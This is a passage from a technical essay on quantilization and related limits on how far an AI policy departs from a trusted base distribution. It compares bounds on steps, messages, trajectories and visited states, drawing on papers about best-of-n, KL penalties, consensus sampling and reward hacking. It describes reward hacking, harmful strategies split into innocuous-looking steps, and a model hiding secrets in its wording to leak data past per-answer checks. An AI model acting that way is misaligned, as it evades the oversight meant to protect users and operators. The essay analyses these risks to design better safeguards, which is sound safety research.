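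Some work for language models comes close to these conditions. An agent that answers unrelated questions from different customers, starting afresh each time, plays something like a series of independent games. Each bad answer harms one customer, and the harms add up. Treating a whole year of answers as one trajectory would make such an agent little better than the base. But Taylor warned that assuming that harm is additive can be very dangerous, because almost all the harm may come from how the separate actions combine.

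### When one step changes the next

Additive harm isn't enough by itself, since the games also have to be independent. In most longer tasks, what an agent does now determines the situation it faces later. Let c̄(h) be the average harm that the base's next action would do after the history h. The per-step guarantee then becomes

E_Q[total harm] ≤ (1/q) · E_Q[Σ c̄(hₜ)].

The expectation on the right is over the histories the quantilizer reaches. So the comparison is with a human who repeatedly takes over for a single action in a situation it has created, rather than with a human who does the whole task.

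These can differ enormously. Suppose an agent moves a company's records to a new computer system in ten stages. At each stage, a human administrator skips a check half the time, independently of the other stages. Skipping saves time, so it scores higher. If all ten checks are skipped, nobody can tell which copy of the records is current, and a human's next command does 100 units of damage on average. If even one check is made, that command does no damage.

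| | Chance of reaching the confused state | Expected damage from the next command there | Expected damage for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human administrator | 1 in 1,024 | 100 | About 0.1 |
| 0.5-quantilizer at every step | Certain | Up to 200 | Up to 200 |

The agent's final command is at most twice as harmful as the one a human would give in the same position. But a human would rarely reach that position, and over the whole task the agent can do 2,048 times as much expected damage as a human. All the damage comes from one command, so the harm in this example is additive. The guarantee is weak because selection at the first ten steps changed what the eleventh step could do.

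A further difficulty arises if no human has ever been in the situation. A language model will still supply probabilities for the next action, but it has to extrapolate from situations that may not resemble this one closely. The designer trusted the base distribution because it described how people behave. After a history no person has reached, it describes the model's guess at how they would behave. If that guess is bad, limiting each action to at most twice its guessed probability gives little protection. Selection over whole trajectories would at least keep such histories rare, if they are rare under the base distribution.

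### What randomness at each step protects against

Choosing at random at each step keeps an agent from pursuing a faulty score with perfect consistency, but this alone need not protect it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a simple example in which an agent's observed reward can differ from the true one. In an honest state, the agent observes the true reward, which is just under 1. In a corrupt state, it observes a reward of 1, but the true reward is zero. One action leads to the honest state and all the others lead to the corrupt one.

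The paper examines two common ways of adding randomness. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise takes one at random. A soft-max agent gives more probability to actions that look better. With many actions available, both agents spend the vast majority of their time in the corrupt state, however much randomness the designer adds, because the corrupt actions look slightly better and almost every random action is corrupt anyway.

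Neither agent is a quantilizer, but the example shows that a per-step quantilizer needs a base that rarely takes corrupt actions. Suppose 99 of 100 actions are corrupt and the base picks uniformly among all 100, so it takes a corrupt action 99% of the time. A 0.5-quantilizer takes one every time and still satisfies its ratio bound. Now suppose the base is a human who takes the honest action 99% of the time. The corrupt actions together have a base probability of 1%, so the 0.5-quantilizer takes one only 2% of the time, even though the ranking is just as misleading. The protection comes from the human rarely taking corrupt actions, since the quantilizer can at most double their probability at each step.

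### Choosing without finishing the task

An agent that selects at each step can draft five emails, rank them and send one, without running or simulating complete attempts at the task. But it needs a score for each step, and many tasks have a meaningful score only at the end. A programmer who spends the first hour writing tests has no working feature to show for it, so if the score counts only features, selection at each step will discard the tests. To avoid this, the agent has to rank each action by how well the rest of the task is likely to go, which requires some of the prediction that per-step selection was supposed to avoid.

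That prediction also depends on who will finish the task. A large rewrite of a program may be a good first step if the agent will then select careful follow-up work, but a poor one if an average human has to finish it. If the designer estimates outcomes from records of humans, they rank actions by how well things would turn out if a human continued, but the agent will continue differently. If the designer assumes that the agent will keep selecting, the value of the current action depends on choices the agent hasn't yet made.

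The ratio bound still holds at each step when the ranking is poor, but the effects of a poor ranking can build up over a long task. If a learned judge slightly overrates messages that sound confident, the agent will favor such messages at each step, and the resulting conversation may sound far more confident than any a human would have produced.

### A person between the steps

With per-step selection, a person can inspect and correct the work after each action, and any correction is available to the agent when it chooses its next action.

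Like an agent bounded at each step, an agent that has drawn a whole policy can use the correction, because its policy covers histories in which a supervisor objects. The proof treats the supervisor as part of the environment, so the bound over policies covers everything the agent does in response to supervision, as long as the base's policies face the same supervisor.

How much the supervisor helps depends on what they can see. The agent that moves the company's records skips only checks that humans often skip, so the supervisor has to look at its accumulated actions to notice anything wrong. The same is true of the exaggerating negotiator.

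Supervision can make the guarantee much tighter if it returns the task to a familiar starting point. Suppose a person resets the situation completely after every five steps, and the agent is a 0.5-quantilizer at each step. The per-step factors of 2 multiply to at most 2^5, or 32, within each five-step stretch. If the harms of the stretches add up, the total expected harm over 100 steps is at most 32 times that of a human working under the same resets. Without the resets, the general bound would be 2^100 times. But a reset has to remove everything that could carry harm forward. If the agent leaves notes for itself or changes a file that the supervisor doesn't restore, the stretches are no longer independent.

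A person might approve ten messages in a task, but could hardly approve a thousand tokens one at a time. The possibility of human intervention is therefore a reason to select at steps large enough for a person to understand, such as messages or tool calls, but little reason to select at each token.

### Chains of moderate steps

The respondent on LessWrong suggested that a chain of moderate actions may have benefits nobody can yet state as a theorem. This isn't unreasonable. A research programme can lead to a discovery that no single person would have produced, even though each day's work was something a competent researcher might do. An agent restricted to the better trajectories of one human may never get that far. If people can understand each step, they also have a better chance of working out afterwards what went wrong.

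The respondent's own example was curing cancer, and MIRI uses the same task to show what the base distribution is supposed to prevent. One way to reduce cancer rates is to increase the rate of some other terminal illness. If this strategy has a low probability under the base distribution, a quantilizer is less likely to adopt it, even when it scores highly. MIRI makes the same argument about seizing control of resources, which a very capable system may have an incentive to do whatever its goal is.

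In both examples, the strategy as a whole looks bizarre, but its individual steps might not. An agent might gain control of more resources by renting one more server a week, and each rental could be normal for a growing company. The harmful cancer strategy might consist of purchase orders, trial protocols and small changes in dosage, all common in medical research. A base distribution over single steps assigns a low probability to some step of the strategy only if that step is unusual in its context.

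## The case for bounding each message

Most purchase orders and server rentals have no effect outside the system until an agent sends a message. Before then, a designer can have the model write 16 versions of the message, score each one as a whole, show the best to a supervisor and discard the other 15, using only computation. A single token is too small to judge this way, and discarded attempts at a whole task are harmless only if they change nothing outside the system.

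The usual method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n complete messages from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call it one of the most widely used ways to improve a model's answers without retraining it. When the model answers only one question, the message is the whole trajectory, so a bound on the message covers everything, but difficulties arise once the model writes a second message.

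### Best-of-n compared with a quantilizer

For best-of-n to send the message y, at least one of the n drafts must be y. Each draft is y with probability γ(y), so the chance that at least one of them is y is at most nγ(y). Therefore

Q(y) ≤ nγ(y) for every message y,

and the expected harm of the message is at most n times that of a base message in the same context. This argument makes no assumption about how the winner is chosen, so the bound holds even if the score is badly wrong.

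A 1/n-quantilizer has the same bound but a different distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities for best-of-n. If F is the chance that a base message scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower, then, barring ties,

Q(y) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

Best-of-n sends a message y only if no draft scores higher than y and at least one scores the same. When every message is individually improbable, a message that outscores a fraction u of the base distribution is about nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely under best-of-n as under the base distribution. For n = 16, this ratio is nearly 16 for the highest-scoring messages, 7.4 at the 95th percentile and 3.3 at the 90th. The quantilizer's ratio is 16 throughout the top sixteenth and zero below it, whereas best-of-16 sends a message from below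 the top sixteenth about 36% of the time.

The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from the same ratio. Averaging its logarithm over the messages that best-of-n sends gives

log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n when u is the largest of n uniform random numbers. Many papers have stated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model gives one of two equally likely answers and the score prefers one of them. However large n is, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats (units of natural logarithm), while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when the n drafts are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long messages. It can be far too high for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", where most drafts say the same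 thing.

| | Best-of-16 | 1/16-quantilizer | 0.16-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 16 | 16 | 6.3 |
| KL divergence, in nats | 1.84 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| Chance of outscoring a base message | 94.1% | 96.9% | 92.0% |

The quantilizer scores higher than best-of-n when both have the same limit on the ratio, as Taylor's optimality result implies. If they are instead matched on KL divergence, best-of-n scores higher, and Beirami and colleagues describe it as almost optimal by this measure. But the guarantee against unknown harm depends on the limit on the ratio, so a designer who wants that guarantee should prefer the quantilizer.

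Quantilizing messages is hardly more difficult. Beirami and colleagues analyse a method called rewind-and-repeat, which redraws the message until its score reaches a threshold. If a base message reaches the threshold with probability w, every message that reaches it becomes 1/w times as likely and the rest are never sent, so this is a w-quantilizer. It takes 1/w drafts on average, so a 1/16-quantilizer averages 16 drafts, the same number best-of-16 uses. Beirami and colleagues note that rewind-and-repeat raises the score more than best-of-n does for the same amount of computation. A designer who doesn't know where to put the threshold can draw 160 messages and send one at random from the best ten. No message then becomes more than 16 times as likely, because each of the 160 drafts has at most a one-in-ten chance of being sent.

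### When more drafts make the answer worse

The limit of n also helps explain why best-of-n fails when the score is flawed. Let ε² be the score's average squared error over base messages. Squared error is never negative, so Taylor's theorem applies to it just as it does to harm, and the average squared error over the messages that best-of-n sends is at most nε². The typical (root-mean-square) error is therefore at most ε√n. If the score is typically off by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error among the selected messages can reach 0.08 with 16 drafts and 0.4 with 400.

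The same term, √(nε²), appears in the main theorem of Huang and colleagues, which limits how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison policy. This term grows with n, while the rest of the bound shrinks because more drafts are more likely to include a good one. They also construct problems in which the loss grows at about the rate of this term. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the score kept rising. The best n depends on the prompt, and in practice a designer may have no way to find it.

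Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which limits the ratio to roughly the largest possible reward divided by a separate parameter β, however many drafts the system draws. They prove that its worst-case performance doesn't decline with more drafts, and that no method can do much better given the same flawed score. A quantilizer with a fixed q has a similar advantage, since extra drafts only locate its threshold more precisely. Both methods still depend on a base good enough for selection within a fixed limit to be useful.

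### A conversation of 20 messages

Suppose an assistant writes 20 messages in a conversation and picks each one as the best of 16 samples. Each message is at most 16 times as likely as under the base distribution. These factors multiply, so the whole conversation can be up to 16^20, or about 10^24, times as likely. The logarithm of that factor is 55.5 nats.

The KL formula gives 1.835 nats for each message and 36.7 for the conversation. These values are lower because most winning messages are not at the very top of the base distribution. The total is still not reassuring, because an average log ratio of 36.7 corresponds to a factor of nearly 10^16.

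Selecting among 16 complete conversations would take the same amount of writing, 320 messages in all, and would limit the factor to 16. To get the same limit by selecting message by message, the designer would have to limit each message to a factor of 16^(1/20), or about 1.15. Best-of-2 exceeds this because it allows a factor of up to 2. The assistant could stay within the limit by taking the better of two drafts for a random 15% of its messages and writing only one draft for the rest.

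The factor of 16 applies to the total harm if the 20 messages go to 20 unrelated customers and the total is the sum of the harms from each message. But if all 20 go to one customer whom the assistant is gradually persuading to take out a loan, the relevant factor may be 10^24.

### KL divergence adds up

The KL divergence of a long text doesn't depend on how we divide it. The log ratio of a trajectory is the sum of the log ratios of its parts, and averaging over the trajectories that the new policy produces gives the chain rule:

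KL(Q‖γ) = Σ E_Q[KL(Q(· | hₜ)‖γ(· | hₜ))].

Here hₜ is the history before part t, and the environment's responses again cancel. The parts can be tokens, messages or anything in between. If the 20 messages have 300 tokens each, the conversation's 36.7 nats come to an average of 1.835 per message, or about 0.006 per token.

The effect of a ratio limit depends on the unit it applies to. A limit of 16 per token would permit a factor of 16^6000 over a 6,000-token conversation. With a fixed KL limit per unit, the total KL allowed also grows with the number of units, but a system can add up KL token by token and get the right total. To enforce a total ratio limit token by token, the system would have to keep a running product and select less strongly as the product approached the limit.

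### What reinforcement learning penalizes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train assistants, rewards a complete reply and subtracts β times the KL divergence from the original model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The software can compute the log ratio of the two models' probabilities at each token and add these up over the reply. By the chain rule, the average of this sum is the KL divergence of the whole reply, so the penalty applies to messages even though the software calculates it token by token.

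For this objective, the ideal policy gives a reply y a probability proportional to γ(y)e^(R(y)/β), where R is the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reply becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under γ, which is about 22,000 times for β = 0.1. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with β = 0.001, in which the odds of a correct reply over an incorrect one grow by a factor of about 2 × 10^434.

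The bound can still be tight. Suppose the reward is 1 for every correct reply and 0 otherwise, and the base model is correct 30% of the time. Then no reply becomes more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely, however small β is. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy samples from the correct replies in their original proportions, so it is a 0.3-quantilizer over messages. With a finely graded reward and a single best reply, the ideal policy in the same limit would always give that reply.

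Training may not reach the ideal policy. Common algorithms also limit how far each update moves the model from its previous version, a technique called clipping. As Jia and colleagues note, clipping alone doesn't strictly limit how far the odds between replies can shift. Even if it kept each update from making a reply more than 1.2 times as likely, the limits would multiply, so 100 updates could make the reply about 80 million times as likely. Some training methods drop the penalty for departing from the original model and rely on clipping alone, which leaves the designer with no fixed base for the guarantee.

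A penalty meant to limit how far a whole message departs from the base should be summed over the message's tokens, not divided by its length. Suppose a model makes one dangerous token 148 times as likely and otherwise writes as the base would. The log ratio for that token is 5 nats, so the summed penalty is 5β. Averaged over a reply of 500 tokens, the penalty is only 0.01β, and the model can reduce it further by writing more ordinary text. An averaged penalty limits the average departure per token, so the total departure it permits grows with length. Jia and colleagues mention that Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training method GRPO, removes normalization by response length.

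If the episode is a whole agent task with one reward at the end, the summed penalty covers the whole task. For rewards between 0 and 1, the ideal policy's total KL divergence is then at most 1/β, because copying the base model has zero KL divergence and loses at most one unit of reward. For β = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats, whether the task has one message or 200. If each of 200 messages has its own reward and penalty, the total can reach 2,000 nats. If the penalty for the whole task is an average over 100,000 tokens, the dangerous token adds only 0.00005β to it.

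Even the summed penalty doesn't restore the ratio bound when the environment is unpredictable. The earlier task requires success on three coin tosses, and tails leaves only one successful action, which the base takes 1% of the time. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy makes that action so much more likely that taking it three times in a row has a combined ratio of about 660,000, compared with the limit of 22,000 for a single message. The average stays within 10 nats, but a run of tails can lead to a much larger departure.

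### Blocks smaller than a message

A system can also select while it is still writing a message. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) divides a reply into blocks of a fixed number of tokens. At each block, the model drafts K continuations, a separate scorer estimates how good the finished reply would be after each one, and the system keeps the best. The system can therefore choose without waiting for K complete replies, but its early choices limit which replies it can still produce.

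Choosing block by block saves a lot of computation. When the goal was longer replies, choosing among 6 drafts at each block gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing among 50 complete replies. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a system that tries to raise the lowest of several rewards, using prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing among 4 drafts of each 16-token block gave a higher worst-case reward than choosing among 16 complete replies of 256 tokens.

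| For a reply of 256 tokens | Best of 16 complete replies | Best of 4 at each 16-token block |
|---|---|---|
| Selections | 1 | 16 |
| Tokens written | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Largest ratio for the reply | 16 | 4^16, about 4.3 billion |
| Upper bound on KL divergence, in nats | 1.84 | 10.2 |

Selecting block by block requires generating only a quarter as much text, but it loosens the ratio bound by a factor of more than 250 million. Mudgal and colleagues focus on KL values below 10, because models show significant signs of overfitting to the score above that.

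Their results also favour larger blocks when KL divergence is the constraint. On helpfulness and harmlessness, smaller blocks generally had a lower win rate at the same divergence, and selecting among complete replies did better than any of the block methods. One likely reason is that the scorer has to rate unfinished text. In their tests, the scorers picked the reply people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model built to rate finished replies. The scorer also assumes that the base model will write the rest, when in fact the system will keep selecting. Scoring complete messages avoids both problems, at least if a message's value doesn't depend on later ones.

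### Two guarantees for a single answer

In copyright, the harm is reproducing a protected work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model's answer with that of a "safe" model trained without access to the work. The model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its distribution over answers is within k bits of the safe model's. When the distance is the largest log ratio, any event E satisfies

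p(E | prompt) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(E | prompt).

This is the ratio bound with 2ᵏ in place of 1/q. If the safe model would write a certain poem by accident with probability 2^(−100), a model with k = 10 writes it with probability at most 2^(−90). Vyas and colleagues also allow ordinary KL divergence as the distance, but the bound on events then also requires that the log ratio is seldom far from its average.

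The guarantee covers one answer to one prompt. Suppose a user asks for the poem in ten parts, and the safe model would get each part right with probability 2^(−10), given the parts before it. The bound of 2^10 then lets the protected model get every part right every time. Each answer stays within the bound, even though the safe model would produce the whole poem with probability only 2^(−100). *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) objects that near access-freeness guarantees nothing when a user sends many prompts, and proves that a model can satisfy the definition while enabling verbatim copying. A single prompt can be enough to get a copy if it draws on the uncopyrightable ideas in the work.

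Vyas and colleagues discuss a prompt that already contains the protected text and asks the model to print it. Their definition permits the model to do so because the safe model would print it too. They consider this reasonable, since a word processor does the same when someone pastes in a text. Permitting it is less reasonable when an agent wrote the earlier messages itself, because the safe model then takes over in a situation it would rarely have created, like the administrator who inherits ten skipped checks.

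Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the method to a designer who has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, but doesn't know which. The system picks a model at random, has it draft an answer and computes the probability of that answer under each of the k models. It accepts the draft with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R drafts in a row, it gives no answer.

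For any set of unsafe answers, which nobody has to specify, the chance of sending one is at most R times the average chance under the s safest models. Suppose one of three models hides a secret in its wording and gives its own answer a probability of 10^(−20), while the two honest models give that answer 10^(−40). With s = 2, the system accepts it with probability 3 × 10^(−20). A person reading the answer might see nothing wrong, since some hidden messages and planted software flaws are provably undetectable by inspection. Reading messages before they take effect is therefore less useful against a model that is hiding something.

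Kalai and colleagues say that their bounds apply per prompt, that leaks can accumulate over repeated calls, and that their definition of harm leaves out harms from multiple interactions. They limit the leak from one answer to log₂(R + 1) bits, which is 4 bits for R = 15. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so 14 answers could leak the whole number within this limit.

Applying the method to whole conversations would close that gap, but the system would rarely answer, because it answers only when several models would give the same response with similar probabilities. Even harmless language models may have little overlap. If two models overlap by 10% on each of 20 independent messages, they overlap by less than one part in ten million on the whole conversation.

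## The case for bounding the states a system reaches

Two conversations can differ in almost every word and still leave a customer with the same loan at the same interest rate. A bound on the text treats them as different events, but the customer cares about the loan. The designer could instead bound how often a system brings about each situation, without restricting how it gets there. This suits cases such as a deleted database or a patient's dangerous blood sugar, where the situation itself is the harm.

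### The share of time spent in each state

A state describes the current situation in enough detail to determine how likely each next state is after each action. A policy's state visitation distribution gives the average share of time the policy spends in each state. Running the policy, stopping at a random step and recording the state gives one sample from this distribution. All steps can have equal weight, or later steps can have less. With geometric discounting, step n has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ for some λ below 1, and as λ approaches 1 the distribution approaches the long-run share of time spent in each state.

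Suppose an agent runs a web service with three states. Normal service scores 1 point an hour. An hour of fast mode scores 4 but requires an hour of maintenance afterwards, which scores nothing. After any normal or maintenance hour, the agent chooses between normal service and fast mode. A human operator chooses fast mode one time in nine, and so spends 80% of the time in normal service, 10% in fast mode and 10% in maintenance. An agent that chooses fast mode whenever it can spends half its time in fast mode and half in maintenance.

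### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, extended Taylor's method to states under the name quantilal control. An imagined adversary gives each state s a hidden penalty P(s), which can't be negative. The penalty must average at most 1 over the time that a trusted reference policy spends in the various states, but is otherwise unrestricted. The agent picks its policy knowing that the adversary will answer with the worst penalty for it. Kosoy shows that it should then maximize

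E[R] − η · exp D∞(Z_π‖Z_σ).

Here π is the agent's policy and σ is the reference policy, for instance a human's. Z_π and Z_σ are their state visitation distributions, and E[R] is the average score over the states π visits. The designer would give up η points of score to avoid one unit of penalty. D∞ is the logarithm of the largest ratio Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) over all states, so exp D∞ is that ratio. Both are infinite if the agent ever enters a state that the reference policy never does.

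The largest ratio appears for the same reason as in Taylor's optimality argument. The adversary does the most harm by putting the whole penalty on the state with the largest ratio, which makes the agent's average penalty equal to that ratio.

In the web service, the human averages 1.2 points an hour with a largest ratio of 1, for a value of 1.2 − η. Using fast mode whenever possible averages 2 points with a largest ratio of 5, for a value of 2 − 5η. Fast mode is better if η is below 0.2, and above that it is better to copy the human's shares of time. Almost equivalently, the designer can set a limit on the largest ratio in advance and maximize the score within it. The table uses a limit of 2.

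| | Human | Top half of the human's time | Best possible policy with a ratio of at most 2 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 80% | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Fast mode | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Maintenance | 10% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Average score | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Largest ratio | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The second column shows what an ordinary 0.5-quantilizer would do if it could draw states directly. It would rank the states by score, double the time in fast mode and drop maintenance. No policy can do this, because every hour in fast mode leads to an hour of maintenance. An agent chooses actions, and the environment determines which combinations of visits are possible. The agent therefore has to find the best distribution among those that some policy can produce, rather than sample from the top fraction of states.

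Kosoy proves that, with geometric discounting, at least one best policy is stationary, meaning that its choice of action depends only on the current state. This holds even if the reference policy uses memory. A best policy that uses memory can be replaced by a stationary one that takes each action in each state as often as the original does, averaged over all the original's visits to that state. The replacement spends the same share of its time in each state as the original, so it has the same score and the same worst penalty.

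But the stationary policy may have to be random. To spend 20% of its time in fast mode, the agent chooses fast mode one time in four. A stationary policy that never randomizes would spend none, a third or half of its time there, depending on what it chooses in each state. Ordinary maximization never requires this kind of randomness.

For a finite environment with known transition probabilities, the computation takes time polynomial in the size of the environment's description. It solves for the share of time spent on each action in each state, and both the environment's rules and the limit on the ratio are linear constraints on those shares. Kosoy concludes that quantilizing in such an environment is not qualitatively harder than maximizing in it, and leaves unknown environments and continuous states for later work.

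Taylor's independent repeated games are the special case where an action has no effect on the next state. In general, quantilal control penalizes the agent for the states its actions lead to, while a limit on each action does not.

### States and trajectories

A bound on trajectories implies the same bound on states. Let f_s(τ) be the share of the trajectory τ spent in state s. Then

Z_Q(s) = Σ Q(τ)f_s(τ) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(τ)f_s(τ) = Z_γ(s)/q.

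The reverse doesn't hold, as the earlier example of the agent that skips all ten checks while moving a company's records shows. If the state records only whether the agent has just made or skipped a check, the agent spends twice as much time in "skipped" as the human does, which a limit of 2 permits. But the human skips all ten checks only once in 1,024 migrations. If the state also counts the skipped checks, "ten skipped" is a separate state, and the same limit allows the agent to reach it at most once in 512 migrations.

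The share of time spent in a state also doesn't measure how long each visit lasts. Suppose a hospital's records are unavailable for one minute each day under human management. An agent could combine the year's 365 minutes into one outage, leaving doctors without records for about six hours. The ratio of the agent's share of time in that state to the humans' share would still be exactly 1. The ratio could reflect this harm only if the definition of the state included how long the outage had lasted.

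A designer who keeps adding history to the state ends up bounding trajectories. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason, defines separate distributions over states, state-action pairs and exact trajectories. If the state is the whole record so far, each final state belongs to exactly one trajectory, so limiting the ratio for final states is the same as limiting it for trajectories. State bounds are therefore most useful when the designer knows which parts of the history the harm depends on and can leave out the rest.

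### Quantilizing over states in 2017

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* was an early paper to apply quantilization to states. In its setting, the danger is a state whose observed reward is far above its true reward. The quantilizing agent explores until it has seen every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold and stays there.

If at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.968 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper assumes that high rewards are common enough for at least 3.2% of the states to pass this threshold. At most one in 32 of these is corrupt, so the agent averages a true reward of at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. It loses at most 0.06 compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. The result is close to Taylor's bound with a uniform base distribution over states, since selecting the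 top 3.2% makes each state at most 32 times as likely.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent can reach every state and stay there. If it can't stay, the paper warns against sampling from the high-scoring policies instead, because most of them may get their reward from a single corrupt state if there are many ways to reach it. The paper's general agent therefore picks policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. The risk that many policies lead to one corrupt state is a strong objection to a base distribution that treats all policies alike. It is a much weaker objection to a human base distribution, because if a human seldom enters the corrupt state, the policies that go there have little total probability.

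In a small grid with four good tiles and one corrupt tile, an ordinary learning agent ended with an average true reward of 0.009, while the quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.8 got 0.765. With only one good tile, the quantilizing agent got 0.049 at the same threshold, far below the 0.45 that an even choice between the good and the corrupt tile would give. Results also varied widely between runs. The paper describes its general agent as unsuitable for practical use and does not resolve the case of infinite state spaces.

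### Penalizing actions compared with penalizing states

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) contains the most direct comparison of the two approaches. The researchers study reward hacking, where a policy trained on a proxy reward earns less true reward than the base policy it started from. They assume the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r above zero over the states and actions the base policy visits. Outside those, the two rewards can differ by any amount.

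Their penalty uses the χ² divergence (chi-squared divergence), which is the average ratio between the two visitation distributions, minus 1:

χ²(μ_π‖μ_base) = E_π[μ_π(s, a)/μ_base(s, a)] − 1.

Here μ is like Z but covers pairs of a state s and an action a. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, as long as the new policy stays within what the base sometimes does, its gain in true reward is at least

(1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

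with each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy. For r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. A proxy gain below 0.3 guarantees no improvement.

No penalty on actions alone can give such a guarantee, and they prove this for a broad family of divergences that includes KL and χ². In their construction, the base policy sometimes leaves a good state for a bad one and can't return. Suppose the discount is 0.99, and the base policy leaves 1% of the time at each step while another policy leaves 2% of the time. The KL divergence between their actions in the good state is only about 0.004 nats, but the bad state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states rises from a half to two thirds. A larger penalty weight doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any fixed weight, some environment has a harmful change in actions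 that gains more reward than it loses to the penalty.

*SAT* (2026), on training teams of language models one member at a time, gives a worst-case figure for the same effect. If every state has the same limit on the KL divergence between the old and new actions, the allowance for changes in visited states grows with 1/(1 − λ)². Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the horizon from about 10 steps to about 100 and makes the allowance 110 times as large. The method keeps the allowance small by limiting each update but, like clipping, it measures each update from the model's current version rather than from a fixed base.

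Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in four environments with many steps. In one, a few automated cars could raise average traffic speed by blocking a motorway on-ramp. The score for a pandemic policy left out some political downsides, and the score for an insulin controller favoured cheap treatment. In a small gridworld, a robot could stand in a sprinkler where all its tomatoes looked watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the χ² penalty, and higher is better.

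| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states | Penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −2.18 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −54.7 | −47.6 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.07 | 9.17 |

The insulin results fit the theory best. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks much like the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalizing actions didn't improve on the base policy there, while penalizing states and actions together removed about a third of the loss. In the traffic results, though, penalizing states alone did worse than penalizing actions and barely better than the base policy. The theorem covers penalizing states alone only if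 rewards don't depend on the action.

The comparison uses the penalty weight that did best for each method on the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. The choice of weight matters in traffic, where one weight for the penalty on states and actions gave −1.15 and a quarter of that weight gave −54.35, nearly as bad as no penalty.

Like KL divergence, χ² is an average and can stay small when one ratio is very large. Suppose the base policy is in some disastrous state one hour in a million and the new policy is there one hour in 10,000. The ratio is 100, but it adds only about 0.01 to χ². The theorem allows for this by stating its bound in standard deviations of true reward. If that state lowers true reward by a million, it contributes about 1,000 to the standard deviation by itself, and a guarantee that the loss is at most 0.1 standard deviations could still permit a loss of 100.

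### The language-model result

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a chatbot with 1.4 billion parameters, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. With no penalty, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. It rose to 16.81 with the usual KL penalty and to 16.94 with a χ² penalty. In a separate comparison judged by another language model, the median win rate against the original chatbot was 51.5% with KL and 52.8% with χ². One of the five KL runs fell to about 12%, while the χ² runs all stayed between 52% and 54%.

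This result supports χ² over KL, but it is not evidence for penalizing states rather than actions. The chatbot received a prompt and wrote one reply, so its actions couldn't affect which prompt came next. In that setting, penalizing actions and penalizing visited states are mathematically the same. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for KL divergence the two penalties are also equivalent when each token counts as an action, provided the state is all the text so far and only the model adds to it.

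They expect the methods to diverge once language models act over several turns or use tools. This seems right, since a customer's reply or an altered file changes the situation in ways that depend partly on chance, and different messages can lead to the same outcome. But the evidence for this prediction comes from the insulin and traffic results, and neither system was a language model.

### Work since *Correlated Proxies*

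Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the χ² penalty gives a weak guarantee against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation. They derive that worst reward and train the policy against it. Their guaranteed gain is

r · (gain in proxy reward) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (gain in proxy reward)²).

For the earlier values of r = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.4, this gives 0.14 instead of 0.125. They report better worst-case returns than the original method in all five of their environments. The improvement doesn't extend to states the base never visits. The correlation doesn't constrain the reward in those states, so the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low and the agent still has to avoid them.

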